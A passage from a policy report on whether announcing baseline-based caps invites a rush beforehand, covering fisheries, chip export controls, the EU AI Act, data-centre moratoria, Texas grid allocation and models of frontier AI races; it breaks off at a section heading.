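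States can also gain by finishing something before a limit applies. At the Washington naval conference in November 1921, the United States proposed that the main naval powers stop building battleships and accept limits that took account of their existing strength. Countries could keep many of their finished ships but would have to scrap those under construction. Japan had put the battleship *Mutsu* into service less than three weeks before the conference opened. The American plan listed the ship as unfinished, but Japan insisted it was complete and was allowed to keep it in exchange for scrapping an older one. To restore the balance, the United States completed two more battleships and Britain gained the right to build two new ones.

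Japan began building *Mutsu* in 1918, long before anyone had called the conference, so the coming talks could have affected only how quickly the shipyard finished her. A ship near completion in 1921 might well have entered service that autumn anyway. The case is better evidence of how much a cut-off can matter in negotiations than of a race, because the dispute over this one ship ended with all three countries keeping or building more new battleships than the original proposal allowed.

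### When the response is large

The following table compares the cases with usable estimates. The percentages measure different things, so a larger number doesn't always mean a stronger response.

| Case | Easiest way to expand | Notice | Estimated response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surf clams | Send out idle boats | About five years | 16% more active boats |
| Cotton and rice | Switch crops on the same land | No promise, but farmers could guess | 1.4–2.3% more acreage |
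| Dutch dairy | Keep or buy more cows | Almost none | No clear response |
| Phoenix Islands | Move boats from elsewhere | About 16 months | 130% more fishing, disputed |
| Tucson land | Bring building forward | Several public warnings | Building about a year earlier |

The clearest increases came from people who could use equipment they already had. Clammers had spare boats, and tuna fleets could sail to the Phoenix Islands within weeks. Farmers barely responded, even though switching crops is also fairly cheap. Their reward was small compared with the price of the crop, and they lost part of it by giving up another subsidised crop. So a large rush seems to require both a cheap way to expand and a reward that is big compared with what people normally earn from the activity.

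How much notice people need to rush before a rule takes effect depends on how quickly they can act. For example, sixteen months is plenty of time to move a fishing boat but not to raise a dairy cow from birth.

Good records matter mainly when people race to build a baseline. Clam boats had to log every trip, so owners could be confident that their catch would count. The tuna fleets needed no such record because their reward was the fish they caught.

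The cases offer little evidence on whether a rush is more likely with fewer actors. The surf clam fishery had 100 to 150 active boats and the Netherlands had about 18,000 dairy farms, but the two also differed in cost and advance notice. Only the naval conference involved a handful of large actors, and that case includes no measurement of how much they sped up.

### The rushes nobody looked for

Researchers are more likely to study a rule if people visibly rushed before it, and journals may be more willing to publish the result. If so, published cases will make rushes look more common and larger than they are. Cases like the Canadian witness's fisheries, where nobody seemed to invest ahead of quotas, could easily go unstudied.

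The researchers in the main studies here chose their cases for other reasons, which makes the problem less serious. Brandt chose the clam fisheries because they were the first American federal marine fisheries to adopt tradable quotas. McDermott and colleagues chose the Phoenix Islands because the reserve was large and famous. The crop studies followed a trade dispute in which Brazil challenged American cotton subsidies. In an economic report for Brazil, Sumner had assumed that the hope of a base update tied the subsidies substantially to current planting, but he and Hendricks later ran a simulation and found only a small effect on corn and soybeans.

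Selection matters more when someone generalises from a single case. McDermott and colleagues estimate that announcing enough new reserves to cover 30 percent of the ocean could temporarily raise the share of the world's fisheries that are overfished from 65 to 72 percent. This assumes that boats everywhere would respond as they did around the Phoenix Islands. The Global Seafood Alliance described mixed results for high-seas catch limits, which is a reason to doubt that assumption. A better estimate would come from listing every reserve or quota system announced over some period and checking what happened before each one, including those with no reported rush.

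## How have AI companies behaved before dated rules took effect?

AI companies and their suppliers have faced several rules whose dates they knew or could guess, including limits on chip exports, the European Union's AI Act and pauses on building data centres. None of these rules divides a capped total according to past computation, so none could have set off a true baseline race. But companies' responses to them can show whether the industry changes its timing to suit a date. The closest to a baseline rule is one Texas adopted in 2026 to share out capacity on its electricity grid.

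### Chip orders before export controls

In October 2023 the US government tightened its limits on AI chip sales to China and gave companies until mid-November to comply. Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, had already completed its orders for that year. Fortune (2023) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia was pushing to deliver some of its 2024 orders before the deadline. On 24 October Nvidia disclosed that the rules now applied immediately, which ended the compliance period more than three weeks early.

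Customers had already placed the orders for 2024, and the deadline gave Nvidia an obvious reason to deliver them sooner, so growing demand is a poor explanation. The window was too short to show how many deliveries Nvidia could have moved up with more notice.

In 2024, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began preparing for possible US restrictions on the H20, then the most advanced Nvidia chip still legal to sell in China, according to KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*, which carries a Nikkei Asia report. They later asked Nvidia for about one million H20s, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May 2025. One source put these rush orders at more than $12 billion. Several billion dollars' worth arrived before the Trump administration announced in early April that H20 exports would require a licence.

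The Standard's *Chinese firms place US$16 billion in order for new Nvidia chips* gives a larger figure, relaying a report in The Information that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025. Both figures come from unnamed sources and probably overlap. GuruFocus' *Chinese Tech Giants Place $16B in Nvidia AI Chip Orders* (2025) puts Nvidia's total sales in China for the year to January 2025 at $17.11 billion. Chinese companies therefore ordered almost as much in three months as they had bought in the previous year, though some of those orders may not have been delivered.

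It is hard to tell how much of this was stockpiling. MT Newswires' *Chinese Companies Ordered $16 Billion of Nvidia Chips* (2025) describes the orders as an effort to get ahead of a ban. But The Standard also cites a Reuters report from February that attributed the surge in H20 orders to booming demand for the low-cost models of DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up. Both explanations could be true, since a company could need more chips this year and also fear a ban next year.

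If companies had only brought forward purchases they would have made anyway, they should have bought less after the ban. The administration let H20 sales resume in July 2025, and The Standard's *Nvidia orders 300,000 H20 chips from TSMC due to robust China demand* reported that Nvidia then ordered more from its manufacturer. One source said strong Chinese demand had persuaded Nvidia not to rely on its existing stock. This suggests that demand had grown. However, the April rule had cut the rush short, so buyers still lacked many of the chips they had ordered, and they might have feared another ban.

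The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would be a better test of how companies respond to a known date. It would have limited chip exports to most of the world, and it gave companies about four months before its main requirements applied. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, just before those requirements took effect. Comparing chip shipments to the affected countries in those months with shipments elsewhere would help to separate a rush to beat the rule from general growth.

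The H20 orders are still informative about timing, even though buying more chips earned nobody a larger allowance. The buyers spent billions of dollars in anticipation of a rule that nobody had announced. Their deliveries depended on how fast Nvidia could supply the chips.

### Launch dates under the EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act gives companies a reason to have products on the market before certain dates. Article 111 contains the transitional provisions for such products. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

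| Type of AI | On the market before | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Exempt until the design changes significantly |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Until 2 December 2026 to mark output as AI-generated |
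| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Until 2 August 2027 to comply |

The exemption for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring, is the most valuable of these. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a company that has lawfully placed just one unit on the market before the date can keep selling the same type and model with no additional duties, provided the design stays the same. The website Agent Liability EU reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, called this "a loophole" because a system could escape the requirements indefinitely.

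A company therefore has a reason to launch early but no reason to sell more, since one early sale qualifies it for the same exemption as ten thousand. The exemption is most useful to a company that can leave a product unchanged for years, because a developer that redesigns its system every few months would soon lose it.

Uncertainty about the exemption's cut-off date could also have caused a rush. In May 2026, before the final text appeared, the technology vendor Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) warned that the cut-off might remain 2 August 2026 even though the EU was postponing the duties. On that reading, a company planning an autumn launch would have done better to launch by August. The EU published its amendments on 24 July, and Cuatrecasas reads them as tying the exemption to the later dates, so a company that had hurried to launch by August for this reason would have gained nothing.

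For frontier developers, the provision on general-purpose models matters more. A model released before 2 August 2025 got two years to comply, while a later one had to comply from its release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI released two open-weight models on 5 August 2025, three days after the cut-off. Either company could probably have launched a few days earlier if the extra time had been worth much to it. Both had already said they would sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models, so they may have expected to do most of the compliance work anyway. The EU also could not fine them under these provisions until August 2026.

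These two launches show only that companies did not reschedule every release because of the date. Other companies may have hurried, but a launch in July 2025 would be poor evidence of it, because AI companies release models all year. Internal schedules, or an unusual cluster of launches in Europe that did not appear in countries without the rule, would be better evidence.

### Data-centre moratoria

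Many American governments have paused new data centres because of worries about electricity, water and noise. Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, reported in August that most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause them. A developer who hears that a council will soon stop accepting applications has a reason to apply before then.

That reason to file early disappears if the council also stops processing the applications it already has. Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences* reports that more than 30 local governments in North Carolina had introduced pauses that temporarily stop them from accepting or approving applications. An applicant who filed the day before a pause began could therefore still have to wait.

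New York gave developers almost six weeks' warning that a pause on data centre permits was likely, which was more than most jurisdictions gave. On 4 June 2026, the state legislature passed a one-year moratorium on permits for data centres expected to draw more than 20 megawatts, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign the bill, but on 14 July she issued a narrower order that paused state environmental permits for very large data centres for up to a year.

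Getlen (2026), in *New York's Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses*, reports plans for 25 more data centres in New York with a combined capacity of 9,797 megawatts, compared with 205 megawatts in operation. These figures don't show when developers made the plans, so they are not evidence of a rush to file before the moratorium. Texas, which had no statewide moratorium, had ten times as much planned capacity. The concern in Getlen's article is that developers will take projects to other states, which would be a different response from filing early.

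Developers also had little to gain from a rush. Matt Kimball, an industry analyst, told Network World's *New York State just hit pause on the AI data center boom* that building a data centre takes three to five years from choosing the site, so a one-year pause makes little difference. Local pauses have had even less effect. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the delayed capacity at 2.3 gigawatts, compared with the 38 gigawatts the industry expected to bring online in 2027. Mondaq reports that developers have also challenged moratoria in court, and that several local governments then withdrew or replaced theirs.

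In newer cases, governments have chosen short pauses or let pauses end. Building Design+Construction's *Memphis opts for short-term data center pause instead of one-year moratorium* (2026) reported the city's choice in early November. Nashville's year-long pause was due to end on 1 December, after which developers could apply under zoning rules passed in July, according to Focal News' *Nashville's Data Center Moratorium Ends Dec. 1, Opening Door to New Projects* (2026). Anyone who counts applications only after that date might mistake a backlog for new interest, so the comparison should include the months before the pause.

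### Texas and the queue for electricity

By mid-2026, ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, had requests for more than 438 gigawatts of power, nearly 90 percent of it for data centres (ERCOT, 2026). This was far more than it could meet, and its record peak demand was about 85.5 gigawatts. ERCOT had been studying each project separately, but any large new project could make the studies of nearby projects out of date.

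On 4 March 2026 ERCOT proposed a rule to study many projects together in a first group called Batch Zero, and state regulators approved it on 18 June. The rule covers sites that would draw at least 75 megawatts, which ERCOT sorts into three classes. "Base load" projects keep the capacity that earlier studies gave them, "studied load" projects compete for what remains and may get only part of what their developers requested, and excluded projects wait for a later batch.

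Dates largely decide which class a project enters. Under the approved rule in ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026), ERCOT accepts most earlier studies without further review if the project had met the old requirements by 4 March. Projects that met them later, but by 10 July, go on a list that ERCOT works through from the oldest qualifying date. It accepts a project's study only if the study took account of the nearby projects already accepted.

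For example, suppose two planned data centres, Elm and Fir, would use the same part of the grid, and neither project's study allowed for the other. Elm qualifies on 10 April and Fir on 20 May. ERCOT accepts Elm's study first, then rejects Fir's because it leaves out Elm, so Fir can enter only as studied load. If Fir had qualified on 1 April, Elm would have lost its protected place instead.

An earlier date therefore gives a company a better claim on a limited total, as a baseline rule might. But under the Texas rule, a company cannot enlarge its claim by using more electricity at an existing data centre before the cut-off. For most projects expecting base-load status, ERCOT uses the lower of the demand figures in two documents, such as the connection agreement and the earlier study.

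A new site could still qualify as base load, however, if it first drew power by 10 July. According to The Energy Mag's *Core Scientific Gets Conditional ERCOT Status for 1 GW at Texas Sites*, the data-centre company Core Scientific received conditional base-load status for 300 megawatts already running at Pecos. Another 300 megawatts there became studied load. A developer could not have built a site from scratch between March and July, but one with a nearly finished site had a strong reason to connect it by the deadline.

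The 4 March cut-off for the easiest route fell on the day ERCOT posted the proposal, so a developer who first learned of the cut-off from the proposal could no longer meet it. Several companies asked for a later date. Crusoe, which builds AI data centres, asked for 1 June, and others asked for 10 July. Cholla, another developer, first asked for 10 July and later for 17 March, 13 days after the original date. *PGRR Comments* (2026), from the Texas utility LCRA, argued that ERCOT should use 10 July, when it would settle the starting data for its study, rather than the day it filed the proposal. ERCOT kept 4 March.

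Developers also had to meet conditions that the look-back date did not cover. Under one route to base-load status, a developer had until July to order all equipment that takes at least 18 months to arrive, instruct builders to start on the grid connection, and secure a customer. It also had to post security for grid upgrades, often at $50,000 per megawatt, or $25 million for a 500-megawatt site. These conditions make it expensive to hold a place for a project that may never be built, but they also give a serious developer a reason to commit money sooner.

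There are signs that developers hurried. On 30 June the law firm Bracewell (2026) posted an article describing them as racing to meet the 10 July deadline. One of its lawyers was helping several developers raise deposits of tens of millions of dollars, and another said that some had turned to private lenders. Bracewell sells advice to these developers, and the article gives no count of them, but it does attribute their haste to the deadline. A rise in total requests could not show that cause, because requests were already growing before anyone proposed Batch Zero. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* reports that ERCOT received 225 in 2025, under a system built for 40 to 50 projects.

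A breakdown of preliminary figures from 28 July helps set an upper limit on estimates of the rush's size. Vegas (2026), ERCOT's chief executive, gave the figures to Texas legislators in *ERCOT Update*.

| Expected class | Projects | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Base load | 150 | 65 |
| Base or studied load, still to be decided | 49 | 25 |
| Studied load | 127 | 114 |
| Excluded for lack of a technical model | 47 | 20 |
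| Excluded for lack of a qualifying study | 315 | 274 |

The 49 undecided projects are those on the date-ordered list, so they met the old requirements after 4 March. They make up about an eighth of the capacity eligible for Batch Zero. Some would have reached that stage by July anyway, so fewer than 49 developers hurried onto the list. Other developers may have rushed to get a first study approved and enter as studied load, or to meet the financial conditions for base load. Without comparable figures for an earlier period, nobody can say how many rushed. Asking for power before the deadline was not enough on its own, since the largest group of projects had no qualifying study.

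Developers who met the deadline could still lose their place. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott told ERCOT to verify data-centre projects before advancing them, and *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes* (2026) announced that ERCOT would postpone classification. ERCOT issued conditional classifications on 3 September. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reported that any data centre that failed the check or did not respond would lose its place in Batch Zero.

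## Would announcing an incumbency-based AI risk rule speed up frontier development?

The Texas developers hurried to secure electricity, not permission to take risks. The claim that announcing a risk rule based on past activity would speed up frontier development is therefore an inference from emissions markets, fisheries and the other cases already described. It needs four premises:

1. Developers expect the rule while they still have time to act on it.
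2. A larger share is worth more to them than it costs to get.
3. They can raise whatever the regulator counts before the cut-off date.
4. Raising it makes a catastrophe more likely.

Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that governments expecting a worldwide ban on advanced AI might stockpile computing hardware first. These governments would want chips that inspectors never find, so that they could keep using them after the ban. A baseline race would also lead developers to buy more chips, but they would want the regulator to see every one, because a hidden chip earns no allowance.

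### Would developers expect the rule and want a larger share?

In late 2026 developers had little reason to expect such a rule. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, joined the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that the accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI. President Trump had also rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*.

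An official announcement would make the rule much more credible, though companies would still doubt that it would survive. If the government dropped the rule, as the Trump administration dropped the AI diffusion rule, a developer that had spent heavily to build a record of activity could lose that money. But a developer can respond to an unlikely rule in small steps, such as moving 2 percent of its chips from serving customers to training. Building a data centre requires a much larger minimum commitment.

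A share of a risk budget may also look trivial to developers compared with the money they could raise by going public. Homeland Security Newswire reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are each trying to dominate the market before they go public, which could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

But if the cap is strict, a developer with no allowance can't build or sell frontier models. Larger commercial gains at the frontier therefore make an allowance worth more and strengthen the incentive to race for one. The objection is stronger against a loose cap, because allowances are worth almost nothing if nobody has to cut back.

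A small reward can also change a decision that depends mostly on a large one, because it only has to make a little extra spending worthwhile. Suppose a developer expects its next model to earn $50 billion and has set its training budget so that the last $1 million of computation brings in exactly $1 million. If that computation also earned an allowance worth $50,000, the developer would have a reason to train slightly more.

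### What the regulator might count

How easily a developer could increase its share depends on what the regulator measures. The entries in this table are this report's own judgements.

| Counted activity | Time needed to raise it | Cost of raising it | Can a developer fake it? | Added danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Weeks | Lost sales to customers | Easily, with useless runs | High if the runs are useful |
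| Chips held | Months or years | High | Not easily, if chips are registered | Low at first, but chips last for years |
| Models released | Days or weeks | Low | Easily, by splitting one model into several | High if testing gets shorter |
| Revenue | Months | Discounts and advertising | Partly, by booking sales early | Mixed |
| Assessed risk | Weeks | Below zero, since safeguards cost money | Easily, by withholding evidence of safety | Highest |

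Training computation is the most likely choice because regulators already use it. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as a possible systemic risk unless the developer shows otherwise. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines how developers could stay below such thresholds without giving up capability. One way is distillation, in which a new model learns from an existing one. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators assume distillation can reduce the computation needed by up to about a factor of ten.

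A baseline would reverse this motive. A developer that could distil a model with 1 unit of computation might train it from scratch with 10, and record ten times as much activity for a similar model. It could also run useless calculations. Either would waste electricity without making AI much more dangerous, like the European chemical makers who may have expanded only "on paper". But a company that had to spend a billion dollars on computation would usually prefer to get a better model from it.

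The count would also become less informative over time. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year. In a two-year baseline period, a unit of computation used at the end could therefore achieve about as much as three units used a year earlier, but each unit would earn the same allowance.

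The same paper distinguishes the number of operations a developer performs from its hardware capacity, which is the number its chips could perform each second. Capacity is harder to raise quickly because a manufacturer has to supply the chips, as the Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H20s found. Chips stored in a warehouse are not dangerous, and counting chips would encourage owners to register them. Barnett warns in *The Closing Window* that governments may lose track of where AI hardware is and find it difficult to recover, and registration would help with this.

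A count of released models is far easier to manipulate. A developer could publish five sizes of one model and claim five releases. A regulator could prevent this by weighting releases by capability, but then the quickest way to gain a larger allowance would be to release a powerful model that is still in testing. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have given up part of its allowance when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

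Basing the allocation on revenue might slow frontier development for a while. Chips that serve paying customers can't do research at the same time, so a developer trying to maximise this year's sales might slow its work on the next model. If the baseline period lasted several years, the developer would need better models to keep its customers, so this effect would probably disappear. Auditors already check company revenue, which makes it hard to fabricate, but a company could still persuade customers to sign next year's contracts early.

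### Why counting assessed risk would reward danger

A regulator might think it fairest to allocate risk using direct measurements of it. Suppose independent assessors judge that Alder, Birch and Cedar each impose 1 percentage point of catastrophic risk in the baseline year. The regulator caps total risk at 0.9 points and divides this allowance in proportion to the assessments. The table shows what happens if only Birch becomes safer or more dangerous before the cut-off date.

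| Birch's assessed risk | Birch's allowance | Allowance for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 (better safeguards) | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 2 (safeguards dropped) | 0.45 | 0.225 |

If Birch halves its risk, it loses 40 percent of its allowance. If it doubles its risk, it gains 50 percent. After the cut-off date, it can restore its safeguards and return to 1 point of risk. It then has to reduce its risk by another 55 percent to fit within its allowance, while Alder and Cedar have to reduce theirs by 77.5 percent. Birch has gained by being dangerous for a year, just as the landowner gains by clearing extra forest while officials are measuring.

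Birch may be able to raise its assessed risk without being more dangerous. Assessors depend heavily on evidence from the developer, so Birch could leave its safety tests unfinished and let the assessors assume the worst. Under this rule, companies would overstate their risks until the cut-off date. After that they would understate them, which is what regulators normally have to worry about.

A developer that doubled its assessed risk to gain a larger share could lose customers, face lawsuits or attract an emergency order to stop. These pressures would limit the race, but an allocation rule that depends on them to cancel the incentive it creates is a poor one. Basing shares on past computation is less perverse, because a developer can increase its computation without becoming careless. However, developers that use equal computation would get equal shares even if one takes far more care.

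### Developers that are already going as fast as they can

If developers already use every chip they can get, a reward for using more may have no effect. In the earlier numerical example, a firm would choose 10 units of activity without a rule, and the expected allowance added 2 to the value of each unit. Suppose the firm has only enough chips for 8 units. At that level, a little more activity would already be worth 2 per unit to the firm without the allowance. The expected allowance raises this to 4, which doubles the firm's incentive to get more chips, but the firm still has only enough for 8 units.

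Electricity may impose a similar limit, as the queue for power in Texas suggests.

Although total computation is limited, developers can change how they divide it. In Gan's model, a lab divides its computation among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. In his illustrative scenario, a lab at "full speed" devotes 50 percent to capability research, 5 percent to safety research, and 45 percent to serving customers. A lab could shift some of that 45 percent to research without buying more chips.

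The shift would save less time than one might expect. Gan follows a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If x is the share of computation that goes to capability research, his assumptions imply that the period lasts T months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.5/x) × (2^1.5 − 1)

When the research share, x, is 0.5, T is 18 months. At 0.95, the most a lab can use while keeping its safety research, T is 14.6 months. Nearly doubling the share saves only 3.4 months because, in this model, quadrupling the computation for research only doubles its speed. Computation also doubles every six months whatever the lab does, so extra effort early on matters less than it would with a fixed supply.

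A baseline race would end at the cut-off date, so the savings would be even smaller. The following figures, calculated for this report from Gan's equations, assume that a lab raises its research share for the first 12 months of the period and then returns it to 50 percent.

| Research share for 12 months | Share left for customers | Months brought forward |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35% | 0.6 |
| 75% | 20% | 1.4 |
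| 95% | 0% | 2.5 |

A company would have to turn away every customer for a year to gain the full 2.5 months, and hardly any company would do that for an allowance. Moving 10 percent of its computation to research is more plausible, but would bring progress forward by less than three weeks. These numbers depend on untested assumptions, including the 50 percent starting point that Gan imposes. If research responds more strongly to computation than he assumes, a sprint would bring progress forward by more.

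Developers could also speed up by outbidding universities and ordinary businesses for scarce chips, which would let frontier companies grow even if the world's chip supply doesn't. Or they could cut testing. A developer that shortens a safety test from six weeks to two can release its model four weeks earlier without more computing power.

Governments have more ways to speed up development than companies do. They can put a data centre ahead of other users in the queue for electricity, lend it money or reserve domestic chips for it. If an international agreement gave each country a share of the permitted risk based on its companies' activity, a government might do all of these before the cut-off date. The objection that developers are already moving at full speed is therefore more convincing for companies than for states. It is also more convincing for total computation than for release dates.

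### Does faster development add danger?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race to superintelligence would probably leave less time to solve the alignment problem (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend). It would also draw money and staff away from safety research. A baseline race could have both effects, since a developer that can't get more people or chips may take them from its safety teams.

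However, slower development is safer only if safety researchers make good use of the extra time. Gan separates the danger of having a powerful model in use, which builds up month by month, from the danger of training a more powerful one whose properties are still unknown. If safety researchers learned nothing in the meantime, slowing down would only keep people exposed to existing models for longer. In Gan's main scenario, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds.

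Even a strong extra incentive might add only modest danger if developers are already racing hard. In Gan's scenario, three labs compete for a commercial prize, and a one-year lead gives a lab 2.5 times its rival's odds of winning. An expected allowance would work much like a larger reward for being ahead. When Gan makes the contest twice as decisive, the labs raise their research share from 50 percent to the 95 percent limit, and the probability of catastrophe during takeoff rises from 75 to 81 percent. When he makes it half as decisive, the probability falls to 49 percent.

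The starting figure of 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not from data. Gan also leaves customer revenue out of the labs' goals, so these labs give up customers more readily than real companies would.

A model trained during a sprint may be nearly impossible to get rid of. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett notes that ordinary training already leaves many copies of a model on different machines. The leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a single portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. A government can restrain the development of such a model by watching a small number of very large data centres, but once the model exists, it has to watch much smaller ones too.

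If a sprint only brings a model forward by a month, the world loses that month. The harm is greater if the extra month takes a developer past a dangerous level of capability just before the cap takes effect, because the regulator's task becomes much harder and a small allowance won't undo that. Barnett adds that nobody currently knows in advance what a model will be able to do, so a developer could pass that level without realising it.

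### What the NBER race model finds

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, presents a related model. Firms compete to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of winning, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI's arrival.

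This trade-off responds to the objection that firms are already moving at full speed. A firm that is already spending all it has can still go faster by shifting resources from safety to development.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the firms devote a larger share of it to speed. This raises both total speed and the chance of catastrophe if someone builds AGI. They also find that a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Beyond that level, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

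UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe harms a firm whether or not it takes part, so the firm may as well compete and hope to win. In an invented example, a firm that stays out faces a 30 percent chance of losing 100, an expected loss of 30. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 35 percent, but the firm also gets a 10 percent chance of a prize worth 80, so its expected loss falls to 35 − 8 = 27. The firm therefore joins, even though this puts everyone else in more danger.

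Firms in this position might welcome a cap because it would let them all slow down together, a point Bueno de Mesquita makes about AI leaders who call for regulation. But if each firm's share under the cap depended on its recent speed, the same firms would first have to race harder to avoid a small share.

Grandfathering could also change the number of firms. Before the cut-off date, the promise of free allowances may attract newcomers, which would raise the danger in this model. Afterwards, large shares for established developers might keep newcomers out, which would lower it. Gan similarly finds that when each lab has its own computation, racing labs put more of it into capability research as their number grows, from 11 percent with two labs to 50 percent with three and 95 percent with four.

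Extra resources always bring AGI sooner in the NBER model, but when there are few firms they can also lower the chance of catastrophe, because each firm can do more safety work. A race to accumulate chips might therefore do less harm among three developers than among ten.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a static model in which each firm chooses once, so it can't show how firms would behave before a rule takes effect. A firm in the model can't build up a record in one period for a regulator to reward in a later one.

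In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a steady rate, and danger begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer stable, but each firm can keep to a safe pace because a disaster would end its own profits. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or a safe pace can be stable, so the outcome depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do.

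An announced cut-off date could be harmful in that middle range. A firm that would otherwise hold back might expect its rival to sprint for a larger share, and decide to sprint too. This is an inference from Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms earn only ordinary profits and receive no allowances. They do find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, since a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival notices.

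### The 2026 calls for a slower pace

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI progress. It said that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, went further, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" (Business Standard, *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*). Danny Sawyer of Google, who signed it, thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred planning to a panicked response later (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

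On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace of AI development. Within nine hours the four biggest AI labs had endorsed the idea, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei proposed that companies first admit independent evaluators, that companies in democratic countries then coordinate on safety standards, and that governments eventually seek global agreements. Although these steps would not give each company a share based on its past activity, they make some kind of limit easier to imagine, and a developer that expects a limit may start to wonder how governments would divide it.

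Antitrust law could cause a long delay between the rule's announcement and the date it takes effect. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that competition authorities could treat an agreement among rivals to slow down as an illegal restriction on output. Existing exemptions offer only partial protection, so companies may need the government's involvement or a new law. If Congress took two years to pass one, developers would have that time to build up activity that might count toward their allocation.

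A pause delays dangerous AI by less if announcing it makes developers speed up before it starts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous level of AI is 36 months away at the normal pace. A government announces a cap that will take effect in 12 months and then halve the pace of progress for two years. Those two years produce only 12 months' worth of normal progress, so the cap delays the dangerous level by 12 months. If developers go 25 percent faster before the cap takes effect, they fit 15 months' worth of progress into 12, which reduces the delay to 9 months.

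| Extra speed before the cap | Months gained from the cap | Months brought forward | Net delay | Dangerous level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0 | 12 | Month 48 |
| 10% | 12 | 1.2 | 10.8 | Month 46.8 |
| 25% | 12 | 3 | 9 | Month 45 |
| 100% | 12 | 12 | 0 | Month 36 |

Developers would have to double their pace for a year to cancel the whole benefit. Calculations based on Gan's equations suggest that moving computation away from customers would bring progress forward by 0.6 to 2.5 months, which is well short of that. But new data centres, shorter tests and government help could add to the total.

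Net delay also overstates the benefit if developers take people from safety work to go faster. Suppose that in the 25 percent case they cut safety research by a quarter for the year before the cap. Safety researchers then get 9 more calendar months but lose the equivalent of 3 months' work, so they complete 6 months' more work than they would have with no rule, which is half the intended benefit.

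The worst result occurs if a government announces the cap and then drops it, because developers would still have sprinted and the dangerous level would arrive in month 33 instead of month 36. If p is the probability that the cap takes effect, the expected net delay in the 25 percent case is 12p − 3 months, so the announcement does more harm than good if p is below one in four. A government that can't carry out its plan would do better not to announce it, but a less likely cap would probably cause a smaller sprint, so the true break-even point may be lower.

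A sprint can also make the later pause less safe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, AI that has got ahead of the safety threshold remains dangerous even after firms stop developing it, until safety work catches up. If safety work advances at half the normal pace of AI development, it would take another 6 months of complete pause to make the 3 extra months' worth of progress safe.

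## Which allocation rules remove the reward for expanding?

Developers can win more allowances by expanding before the rule takes effect only if their current activity still counts and the formula rewards more of it. A regulator can therefore remove the reward by counting only activity that is already over, or by choosing a formula under which extra activity earns no extra allowances. Both approaches create problems, some of which are worse for AI than for fish or coal.

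### Counting only what is already over

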